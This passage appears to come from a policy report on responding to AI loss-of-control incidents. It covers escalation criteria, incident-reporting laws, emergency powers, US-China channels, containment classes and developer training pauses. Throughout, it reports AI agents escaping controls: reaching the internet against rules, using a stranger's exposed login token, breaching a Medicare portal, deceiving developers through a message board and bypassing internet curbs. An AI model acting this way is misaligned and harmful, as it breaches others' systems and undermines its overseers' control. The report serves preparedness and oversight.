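Waiting for a second alarm uses up warning time. If an attack takes four days, the second alarm arrives on day three and the response takes two days, officials will be more confident that the threat is real, but their response will finish a day late. They should take a small, reversible step after the first alarm, so that they have time to check before deciding on anything drastic. An annual trust survey can reveal a slow decline, but it is too infrequent to trigger a response to a sudden crisis.

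Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies file "if-then" plans in advance, stating the threshold, the action it triggers and the resources committed to that action. He expects companies to resist because fixed triggers limit their discretion. He also notes that without steady funding, continuous monitoring of the indicators is reduced to occasional checks.

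### When an incident needs other countries

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. In simplified form, an assessor asks:

1. Did an AI system help to cause it?
2. Is this type of incident in scope, given that some jurisdictions exclude military uses?
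3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation?
4. Is it part of a pattern of related incidents?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is it?
6. Could it spread across borders?
7. Is any of the harm irreversible?
8. Was it a near miss, or a warning of a hazard?

The result is escalation, an alert that offers information or support, or no action.

The third criterion matters most for loss of control because it can be met before any harm occurs. Its examples include the theft of a dangerous model's weights and an AI system evading its developer's control. A developer can see that someone has copied the weights but usually can't see what the thief does with them, so a response that requires confirmed harm may come too late.

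Read literally, this criterion covers OpenAI's agents by 26 May, when they broke the rules by reaching the internet. Governments may not want a call every time an agent gets past a firewall, so the criterion probably needs a minimum severity, such as unauthorised use of someone else's account. The agents would still have met that stricter criterion on 13 May, when one of them used a Hugging Face user's exposed login token.

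The fourth criterion covers harm that builds up from many small cases. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised fake images an hour, though no single image would have called for an international response. Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on 10 incidents, including this one. The test resulted in escalation for five, an alert for two and no action for three. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

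### Why developers' thresholds differ

Frontier developers have their own thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording for cyberattacks and found that the companies measure different things. OpenAI's "High" threshold is based on what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's is based on additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model can therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold because the company dropped the category.

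A company can test in a laboratory whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but the test doesn't show how much damage the model would do in the world. A threshold based on expected harm is closer to what a government cares about, but applying it requires estimates of the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage from each. Companies run many of the tests internally, so outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed a threshold. If one company uses a weaker trigger, its competitors face pressure to do the same.

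Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on AISI's simulated network attack. Stronger safeguards would apply once a model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text models process). The budget matters because models complete more of the attack when they can process more text.

To keep the result from depending on a single lucky run, the threshold requires the lower end of a confidence interval, a range of plausible completion rates, to be above zero. But with the type of interval used, one success in any number of runs is enough, so the requirement adds nothing. The larger problem is that the test can miss a dangerous model. A model that completes the attack 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing all 10 runs and staying below the threshold. With 50 runs, that chance falls to about 8 per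 cent.

### Duties to report incidents

Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should be compulsory because developers see most hazards first and have the least incentive to report them. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring it.

| Law | When it applies | Deadline after discovery | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable public authority |
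| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | State government |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Since August 2025 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Probably from December 2027 in practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | National market surveillance authorities |

California's law requires loss of control to be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury, so neither the Hugging Face attack nor the Medicare breach would be reportable on that ground. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether that clause covers the agents' message board is arguable either way. New York's shorter deadline starts on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE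 Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, and was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed high-risk duties to December 2027 and, for some systems, August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its start date probably hasn't changed. But the EU also appears to have postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, and until those apply, Article 73 seems to bind almost no providers.

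None of these deadlines would have guaranteed Services Australia an earlier warning, because the reports go to regulators in California, New York or Europe. The time limits also start only once the developer knows about the incident, so a developer that searches its logs less often can report later. For the Medicare breach, even a 72-hour limit might not have started until August, up to 54 days after the agent got in. Requiring developers to search their logs at fixed intervals would remove the advantage of searching less often.

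## Who takes charge, with what legal powers, and how governments reach each other

A warning helps only if it reaches someone with the power to act on it. Services Australia could take its Medicare portal offline because it ran the portal, but it had no power over the agent that had broken in, which belonged to an American company. In a joint breakdown, the people who saw a problem would often work for a different organisation from the people who could stop it, possibly in another country.

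Five jobs need a named owner before that happens:

- declaring the emergency, which can release special powers and money;
- ordering disconnection, which means telling the operator of a data centre, network or power supply to cut off an AI system;
- directing economic support, including who gets emergency payments and scarce supplies;
- speaking to the public;
- ending the emergency, which means giving back the powers and letting services restart.

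One person probably shouldn't do all five. Whoever orders a shutdown will want it to look justified, so somebody else should help decide when it ends. The people responsible for disconnection and economic support need to talk before an order goes out, because a shutdown that stops payments creates hardship that economic support then has to relieve.

### The United States

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the Force has 120 days to examine AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government.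 Its leaders should also review how the government learns of AI incidents and how it could respond better with its existing powers. The deadline is about 1 February 2027, and no findings were public by late November 2026.

The Force has a coordinating role, and nothing in the published descriptions lets Clayton order a company to disconnect a model. None of the four leaders runs the Treasury or the federal disaster agency, so other officials remain responsible for economic support. ExecutiveGov traces the Force's legal basis to an executive order of 29 September, but STL.News describes that order as being about terminology. The disagreement makes little difference to Clayton's powers, because an executive order cannot give agencies authority over private companies that Congress has not granted.

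The Justice Department set up its own task force on 13 October to coordinate cases against foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. That purpose does not cover an AI agent that attacks without anyone telling it to. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) addresses this case and lists ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that breach their operator's controls and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. A company may need days to rule out an attacker, so it could be late to recognise a control incident. The ninth practice is to notify the government, but all ten are voluntary.

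The federal government is also updating its plan for the most serious cyberattacks, according to Snyder's blog post *The U.S. Government Has Developed A Plan*, which relays a Newsweek report. Under the draft, a coordination group would run federal operations, the FBI would investigate and counter the threat, and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, would help the victims.

Ordering disconnection is the hardest of the five jobs to assign. Several statutes might apply to a data centre, but an AI emergency might not meet their conditions.

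| Law | What it allows | Difficulty in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president declares an emergency, which activates powers in other laws | Creates no power over data centres itself |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | The president blocks dealings in which foreigners have an interest | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Communications Act (1934), section 706 | The president closes or takes over facilities for wire communication | Requires war or a threat of war, and a data centre may not count |
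| Federal Power Act, section 215A (added in 2015) | The energy secretary orders emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time | The order must protect or restore the electricity grid |

These powers are strongest against a foreign enemy and weakest against an American company's own model running in America, which is much closer to what happened in the Hugging Face attack.

A president could give the order anyway and defend it in court. President Truman tried this in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no authority to do so. An order of doubtful legality might therefore work for the first few days if the company obeys.

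State governors may have clearer powers. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, many state emergency laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Many also let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property, the institute notes. A governor could use such a law against a data centre, but only within the state.

### Britain

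Britain could use its general crisis system for an AI emergency without changing it. *The Amber Book* (UK government, 2025), the central government's crisis manual, describes three levels of response. Local services handle most emergencies. If they need national help, a lead department coordinates it. In the most serious crises, the Cabinet Office coordinates the whole government through COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms.

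The choice of lead department is a weak point. Because the national risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, ministers might have to decide during the crisis whether the science department, the Home Office or the Treasury should lead. The principle of starting locally also suits floods better than AI, because local services can see that a river has burst its banks but not what a model is doing in a data centre.

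Central government might also miss an AI incident. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in *AI incident reporting* (2024) that the science department had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents.

Legal powers are less of a problem. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency as something that threatens serious damage to human welfare, to the environment or, through war or terrorism, to the country's security. Ministers would probably rely on human welfare in responding to a rogue AI system, since it is neither war nor terrorism. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to supplies of money, food, water or energy, so a long payment outage could qualify even if nobody knew the cause.

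In such an emergency, ministers can make regulations with the force of law, including rules for requisitioning property, but only if existing law would be too slow or might not work. This power is probably enough to order a data centre to disconnect. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. The government did not use these powers even for Covid, so officials have no experience of using them in a national crisis. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill of November 2025 would also give ministers a narrower power to direct data centre operators when national security is at risk.

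### China

China has gone furthest in listing AI as a possible national emergency. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as threats that require monitoring and prevention, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

Under China's Emergency Response Law, officials first try to prevent and prepare for emergencies, then watch for signs of one and issue warnings, then respond and rescue people, and finally rebuild. A national standards committee applied the same four phases to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025, which sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. A company that followed the guidelines would prepare its response in the first phase, monitor its model's inputs and outputs in the second,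 deal with the incident in the third and assess its own performance in the fourth.

The law also concentrates authority in one level of government, which leads the response, publishes information about it and ends the special measures once the danger is under control. A higher level takes over if the emergency spreads. Only the State Council or the standing committee of the national legislature can declare a full state of emergency. Officials would probably face few legal obstacles to disconnecting a data centre.

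Governments might hear about the problem late. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease later named Covid-19. National investigators later found the reprimand improper. An engineer with bad news about a model could face similar pressure to stay quiet.

Zhang and colleagues add that China's AI rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want developers to commit in advance to specific safeguards at specific levels of dangerous capability. Such commitments would help mostly in the first two phases, and they say they are more interested in preventing emergencies than in preparing for them.

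The table compares the three systems by job. Some entries are interpretations of general law, because none of the three countries has had to apply it to a national AI emergency.

| Job | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the emergency | President, or a governor within one state | Ministers, through emergency regulations | State Council or legislature's standing committee for a full state of emergency |
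| Order disconnection | No clear federal owner if the model is American | Ministers, through emergency regulations | Probably the government leading the response |
| Direct economic support | Congress for new spending, Treasury and Federal Reserve for emergency lending | Treasury, with the Bank of England for banks | State Council |
| Speak to the public | President, or whoever he chooses | Lead department, or the centre once COBR is running | Government leading the response |
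| End the emergency | President, or Congress if it can override a veto | Ministers, or automatic expiry after 30 days | Government leading the response, with no fixed date |

### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

A government with the power to disconnect an AI system could also use that power to silence a news site or an opposition party that uses the same data centre. Ministers would be most tempted to do so in a joint breakdown, when they would face an angry public and could blame almost anything on AI. Even a suspicion that they were abusing the power would make people less willing to obey an honest order.

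Governments are often slow to give emergency powers back. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. Congress can pass a resolution to end such an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end the emergency he had declared to pay for a border wall.

An AI emergency would be unusually easy to prolong, because officials could always say that a hidden copy of the system might still be running. Emergency powers that last until someone proves that no copy is running may never end.

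The Cato Institute argued in October 2026 that American states should therefore limit emergency powers before they need them for AI. Its proposals cover four things:

- Trigger: a governor would need objective, verifiable findings, for instance from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a company's unexamined internal warning would not be enough.
- Approval: the declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days.
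- Duration: it would expire on a fixed date, and each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence.
- Scope: the legislature would list which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as commandeering property.

During Covid, two US states limited their governors' emergency powers. The Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and the state health department had to reissue some restrictions under a different law. Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution in 2021 so that a declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Cato considers both changes reactive and needlessly partisan because they came after governors had used the powers. Settling the limits before an emergency would also spare a government the kind of interruption Michigan had.

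### When the limits themselves cause delay

Cato says its limits would not prevent a governor from responding in the first hours. That is true of approval and expiry, which take effect later, but it seems wrong for the trigger, because the governor would have to wait for an independent finding. At the start of an AI emergency, a company's internal warning may be the only evidence available.

The limit on scope could also backfire. An order to disconnect a private data centre resembles commandeering property, so a legislature that banned commandeering without expressly allowing such orders might accidentally ban both.

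Chatham House puts more weight on speed and wants contingency powers that start automatically under pre-defined conditions, with judicial limits and strict transparency. Governments could then demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions on operations and contact other countries. But any false alarm would become a declared emergency, and an attacker who knew the trigger could set it off. An automatic start is probably safe for data demands but too risky for a regional shutdown.

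A two-stage rule would deal with most of these worries. A minister could order a narrow disconnection on the written advice of a named technical official. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless an independent body confirmed the advice, and after 14 days unless the legislature approved. The same evidence could not justify a second 72-hour order. This rule would let the minister act within hours. If the independent check had to come first and took two days, an AI system that needed only one day to spread would do so before the minister could act. Compensating companies that lose money through a mistaken order would make them more willing to obey.

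A contingency plan also needs rules for ending the emergency response. The Amber Book separates the acute phase of a crisis from an enduring phase, when the situation is stable but still harmful and the government responds mostly through ordinary policy. This suggests ending emergency powers one at a time. For example, one data centre might have to stay disconnected for weeks after payments had recovered, but that would not justify keeping travel restrictions.

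Somebody also has to decide when the AI system can restart. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a day after the company resumed testing in July 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend verifying containment before agents resume work. In a national emergency, people who did not make the repairs should do that check.

### Keeping government running when its own tools fail

Continuity of government means keeping a government working when it loses people, buildings or communications. Much of the planning dates from the Cold War, so it provides successors for dead or missing leaders and backup places to meet. In an AI emergency, ministers might be alive and in their offices, with working computers that show them false information.

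Officials increasingly use AI to summarise reports, translate and draft, so a crisis team that disconnects a model its own staff rely on loses part of its capacity when it most needs it. Each crisis centre needs a list of its AI tools, with the model and data centre behind each one, and a way to do the same work by hand. Staff could check that the list is complete by working for a day without those tools.

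Communications often have hidden dependencies of the same kind. The US Government Emergency Telecommunications Service gives officials' calls priority on commercial phone networks, so it helps when those networks are congested but not when they fail. Snyder reasonably asks how officials would talk to each other if the power grids were down, though the post is alarmist. Radios or satellite phones with their own power supply would help, as would meeting places agreed in advance. The Amber Book has a chapter on keeping COBR's arrangements working through disruption.

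An attacker or an AI system could imitate a minister's voice to cancel a real disconnection order or give a false one, so a data centre's night manager needs a way to check orders. The manager might call back on a number kept on paper, ask for a code word and require a second official to confirm. The plan has to allow time for these checks, which might take 20 minutes.

Ministers may also be out of reach. A plan could let a named official order a narrow disconnection, perhaps for six hours, if no minister answers within 30 minutes. This would reduce the risk of paralysis but increase the risk of a mistaken order, so the power should be limited in scope and duration.

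Legislatures need similar arrangements, because a rule that powers lapse after 14 days works only if members can meet and vote. The US House of Representatives let absent members vote through colleagues from May 2020 until January 2023, which required only a change to its own rules.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments said they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "SI" for AI.

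Since then, most of the progress has been in public statements. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

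Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included that agreement. None of these accounts mentions the channel opening. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

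The channel would be most valuable when one country's AI system is found in the other's infrastructure. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players wanted to confront China if it had launched the attack and to work with China if rogue agents had. A government that quickly received the message "this system is ours and we have lost control of it" could use it to choose between those responses.

The message would also be an excellent cover story for a deliberate attack, so the other side would want evidence. A useful alert might contain:

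- the name of the system and where it is running;
- what it has done so far, with technical records that the other side can check;
- whether the sender can still stop it;
- what the sender wants the other side to do, and by when.

Neither the US nor China has said publicly what counts as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Each would need different people on the call. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng have led the talks on the dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Both are economic officials, which suits a market crash, but they would need engineers with them to deal with a rogue system.

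A hotline also depends on the other side being willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined. Regular test calls between duty officers, with a commitment to acknowledge each message within an hour, would be a modest start. They would also hold up better during a political quarrel than a line that only leaders use.

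### Agreements prepared in advance

Two countries cannot on their own handle an AI system that is running in ten. Chatham House recommends drafting agreements now and leaving them dormant until a crisis creates the political will to adopt them. Governments would have to agree on the core terms in advance, including the main obligations and compliance procedures. The rest should be divided into modules, so that governments can choose the ones that fit the crisis. They should rely on existing bodies to monitor and enforce the agreement, since they could not set up a new one in a week.

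Some protocols don't need a treaty. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. The UN's digital technology office could write procedures for incidents that cross borders. The board would cover part of the economic domain and the UN office part of the technical one, so someone would still have to connect them. If a shutdown request went only through the technical network, the G20's finance ministries might have no warning of it.

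Chatham House also proposes teams of technical experts from allied countries who could start work immediately, probably drawn from the international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes already test models together and have agreements with frontier developers. Allies are the realistic starting point because they trust each other with sensitive information, but the response to an incident involving China would then depend on much weaker ties.

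### When the computing is in another country

A government that traces a dangerous system to a foreign data centre cannot simply order it to disconnect. It has four main options, and the first two are much better than the rest:

1. Ask the company. A developer or cloud provider can often stop its own systems in any country within minutes, if it wants to.
2. Ask the host government to order the disconnection under its own law.
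3. Block traffic from the data centre at home, which protects some domestic systems but leaves the AI system running.
4. Disable the data centre without permission, for instance through a cyberattack, which the host may treat as an act of aggression.

The second option works only if the host government has a law it can use. If Australia asked Washington to stop an agent that an American developer refused to stop, American officials would have to rely on the doubtful statutes described above. Many of the leading developers are American, so this gap in American law matters to many other countries.

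The host may hesitate to disconnect a data centre because its own hospitals use it, or because it suspects that the evidence is false. An agreement could settle in advance what evidence the requesting country has to supply, how quickly the host must reply, who pays for the damage and when the disconnection ends.

The Budapest Convention on cybercrime offers a partial model. Its members keep contact points open around the clock so that investigators can ask each other to preserve computer evidence before someone deletes it. The convention doesn't cover shutting down an AI system, and China has not joined.

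A government can also use trade rules in advance to influence who rents computing abroad. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such rules may keep some dangerous systems from running, but they are too slow to stop one that is already running. China opposed the restrictions three days before its president met Trump. A government angered by them may be less helpful when it receives an alert.

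### Which steps need a decision and which need a law

Leaders could take many of these steps without asking a legislature.

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Name an owner and a deputy for each of the five jobs | A decision by the head of government |
| List AI emergencies in the national risk register | A decision by ministers or officials |
| Keep draft orders and contact lists on paper, and test them | A decision and a small budget |
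| Agree who staffs the US-China channel and what an alert contains | An understanding between the two governments |
| Have data centre operators promise to disconnect on request | Contracts |
| Make developers report control incidents to the US government | Probably a new federal law |
| Order an American data centre to disconnect an American model | A new federal law, to be safe |
| Limit the length and scope of emergency powers | A new law, or in some states a constitutional amendment |
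| Oblige a country to act on a foreign request | An international agreement, often with a domestic law behind it |

Some work under existing powers has begun. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, plans to revise its main incident guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on AI systems that cause harm through misuse or malfunction. Guidance and contracts may be enough when a developer wants to cooperate, but they are no use if it refuses or if its lawyers want to see a valid order before it acts.

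The laws will take longer and may not pass before an incident changes political support for them. Legislators can still draft them now, including limits on the powers they grant, and keep them ready, as British officials had done with the influenza bill that the Coronavirus Act was based on.

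## Stopping AI systems that are out of control

An official with the legal power to disconnect an AI system still has to decide how much to disconnect. Closing one account might be enough, or the official might have to shut down a data centre, a region's networks or the power supply. Each step up harms more people who have nothing to do with the AI system. Four plans published since July 2025 are relevant to that choice, but only one goes through it step by step.

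### Four plans for different parts of the job

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent to order medicines. The agent starts placing orders that nobody approved and continues after staff tell it to stop.

Apollo Research's playbook would have been most useful months earlier. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) think researchers understand too little about which abilities and tendencies in a model lead to loss of control. They therefore concentrate on three things that people can set from outside:

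- deployment context, meaning where and for what purpose an organisation uses the system;
- affordances, the resources through which the system can affect the world;
- permissions, what the system may do with those resources.

The hospital group would first classify medicine ordering as high-stakes and work out what else would fail if the ordering went wrong. It would then identify the resources the agent needs, which include the suppliers' ordering sites but not the payroll. Finally, the group would grant the narrowest permission that still lets the agent do its job, such as placing orders up to £5,000, with a pharmacist approving anything larger. If the agent misbehaved, staff could stop it by closing a few supplier accounts.

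Stix and colleagues expect commercial pressure to lead to wider access and looser permissions for AI systems. They predict a "state of vulnerability" in which these systems have enough access to cause loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be a system with the wrong goals or an ordinary malfunction, so giving systems the right goals would not remove the danger. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how likely any particular scenario is.

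Somani and colleagues focus more on when the hospital's problem becomes one for the government. They want developers to write and rehearse escalation protocols and to prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough. Containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes the kind of emergency threshold that Somani and colleagues found missing, though only for national security threats. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case" for it, and any event that weakened one of the case's claims would count as an incident. The developer would have 24 hours to tell the government, which could then coordinate emergency containment. If the developer had claimed that the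 model always obeys a stop command, it would have to report a single ignored command, even if no one had been hurt. A developer could reduce what it has to report by claiming less, so the government would have to require certain claims.

The third plan, also from RAND, is *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning and an Outline to Get Started* (Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). According to Gruetzemacher, whose own plan is the fourth, it concentrates on the institutions and governance that a response needs. Gruetzemacher's plan gives the most detail on what to switch off but leaves out detection and verification. Hospital managers who had only his plan would know how to cut off the agent but would have no help deciding whether they needed to.

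### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher divides recoverable incidents into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental incident, control fails because of how systems are connected. For example, the purchasing agents of several hospital groups might react to each other's orders and buy up a region's supply of a drug within minutes. Because the agents aren't acting against anyone, disconnecting them ends the problem.

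Circuit breakers suit these cases because they are automatic and easy to reset. American stock exchanges, for instance, normally halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day. Power grids and nuclear reactors have their own versions, which is why Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce breakers for AI now without losing much political support.

In an adversarial incident, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. One proposal for these incidents is to escalate the response in steps, an idea taken from nuclear strategy. Each step needs a deliberate order from a higher level of authority and stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

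Responders may not know whether an incident is an accident or an attack, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how to tell. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise run by Smith and colleagues had a similar problem. If responders mistake an attack for an accident, a breaker that resets itself could give an adversarial system its access back, while treating an accident as an attack could keep hospitals offline for days without reason. A reasonable compromise is to let the breaker trip automatically in both cases but require a person to approve the reset.

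Gruetzemacher also wants breakers to fail safe, so that a damaged breaker disconnects the AI system. This protects technical control but puts services at risk, because anyone who can damage the breaker can cause an outage. A hospital should have a working backup before it installs such a breaker.

### Three classes of containment

Gruetzemacher sorts containment into three classes by how much infrastructure it disrupts. He says each step needs approval from a higher level but doesn't specify which offices would give it, so the table's third column is partly an interpretation.

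| Class | What responders do | Who authorises it | What it interrupts | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Watch the system closely, isolate it, or disconnect at most one data centre | The developer or site operator | One company's services and that site's other customers | Restart in a restricted mode, check, then reconnect |
| 1 | Shut down groups of data centres, cut or divide networks, disable robots | A minister or head of government, with other governments if the system has crossed borders | Potentially payments, deliveries, phones and hospital records | Reconnect in stages after verifying that the threat is gone |
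| 2 | Shut down power and production over wide areas | The highest political authority | Water, food, medicine and heating, possibly for billions of people | Restart by hand, with two people confirming; networks may have to stay off |

For a circuit breaker, the same people would give their approval in advance by setting the limit.

The gap between Class 0 and Class 1 is probably large. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident would rarely require disconnecting just two or three data centres, because a system that has spread beyond one is likely to be in many. The best time to stop a capable system is therefore the short period when it is already acting on its own but still depends on computers that responders can identify. If responders delay, a problem confined to one company could become a national one.

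Technical control conflicts most directly with the other two domains in Class 1, because a network shutdown may also stop card payments and the messages that explain the shutdown. Even 20 minutes' notice would help the people responsible for payments and public messages.

Gruetzemacher reserves Class 2 for cases in which people are about to lose control of their future altogether. Automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for these cases because a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe. But he suggests that operators may need instructions to shut down by default if they cannot reach anyone in charge. Such instructions would be dangerous in a joint breakdown, when phones might fail for ordinary reasons. Operators who mistook a broken phone network for a fallen government could cut off the power people needed to recover.

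He also proposes that each class of containment should begin once an incident has done roughly as much damage as the containment would. This keeps responses proportionate, but past damage is the wrong measure. Suppose a system has done £50 million of harm and will probably spread to a hundred more data centres tomorrow. If officials wait for the harm to reach £1 billion before ordering a £1 billion shutdown, the shutdown may no longer work. They should compare the shutdown's cost with the harm it can still prevent.

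### Removing the threat before restoring services

Containment may leave working copies of a system in place, so Gruetzemacher puts a step called threat neutralisation between containment and recovery. If the incident starts again after engineers reconnect everything, the country will already have used up money, supplies and public patience. An incident restarted on a small scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents returned to the internet a day after testing resumed.

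Neutralising AI systems after an accident may only require disabling whatever let them trigger each other, but it is much harder after an adversarial incident. Engineers could restart machines in a safe mode that allows only diagnosis, or restore power with networks disconnected. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would give almost complete confidence that the systems had been neutralised, but Gruetzemacher doubts anyone would do this unless the damage had been nearly existential.

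Officials can't wait for certainty, so they need a rule for when to stop searching. Suppose a shutdown costs £200 million a day, a relapse would cost £5 billion, and there is a 40 per cent chance that a working copy of the AI system remains. Suppose also that each day of searching halves that chance. The first day lowers it by 20 percentage points, which is worth £1 billion (0.20 × £5 billion). The second day is worth £500 million and the third £250 million. The fourth would be worth £125 million, less than the shutdown costs per day, so officials should reconnect after three days and accept a 5 per cent chance of a relapse.

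If they can restore power and keep only the networks off, the shutdown might cost £50 million a day. Searching is then worthwhile for five days, by which time the remaining chance falls to about 1 per cent. Staged restoration gives engineers more time to search. The calculation treats every day of shutdown as equally costly, but real costs would rise as fuel and medicine ran out. Reserves of food and power would largely determine how long a search could last.

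### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers can act before any government does. Gruetzemacher argues that without significant new regulation, they are probably the only ones who can keep an adversarial incident within Class 0. In 2026, two developers stopped some of their own work, mostly reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | What has resumed |
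|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Apparently all of it |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The run |
| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Apparently the training; the tests are unclear |
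| OpenAI, September | All other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | No fixed end | No restart reported by early October |

The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios. Anthropic described its pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI said it would end the September pause only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It is unclear whether OpenAI has ended that pause since early October.

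Reports differ on how quickly OpenAI acted before its September pause. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet restriction. OpenAI stopped that run and announced the wider pause by 25 September, at most five days later. But AP linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites, which would mean the response took considerably longer.

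The incident on 20 September came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. It may have involved a different run, but a two-week pause and new controls had evidently not removed the problem.

These were also easy cases. The companies stopped work on computers they controlled, nothing suggests that the AI systems resisted, and no hospital or bank is known to have lost a service it relied on. Stopping a model that thousands of businesses use every day would be much harder, and neither company has publicly tried it.

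Outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts of what has been stopped. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a group that works on AI law, called companies' voluntary reports insufficient. Arnold wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate, and more insight into how developers use models internally. Letting an inspector see how much computing power a paused project is using would be a useful start.

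### Why a pause does not reach open-weight models

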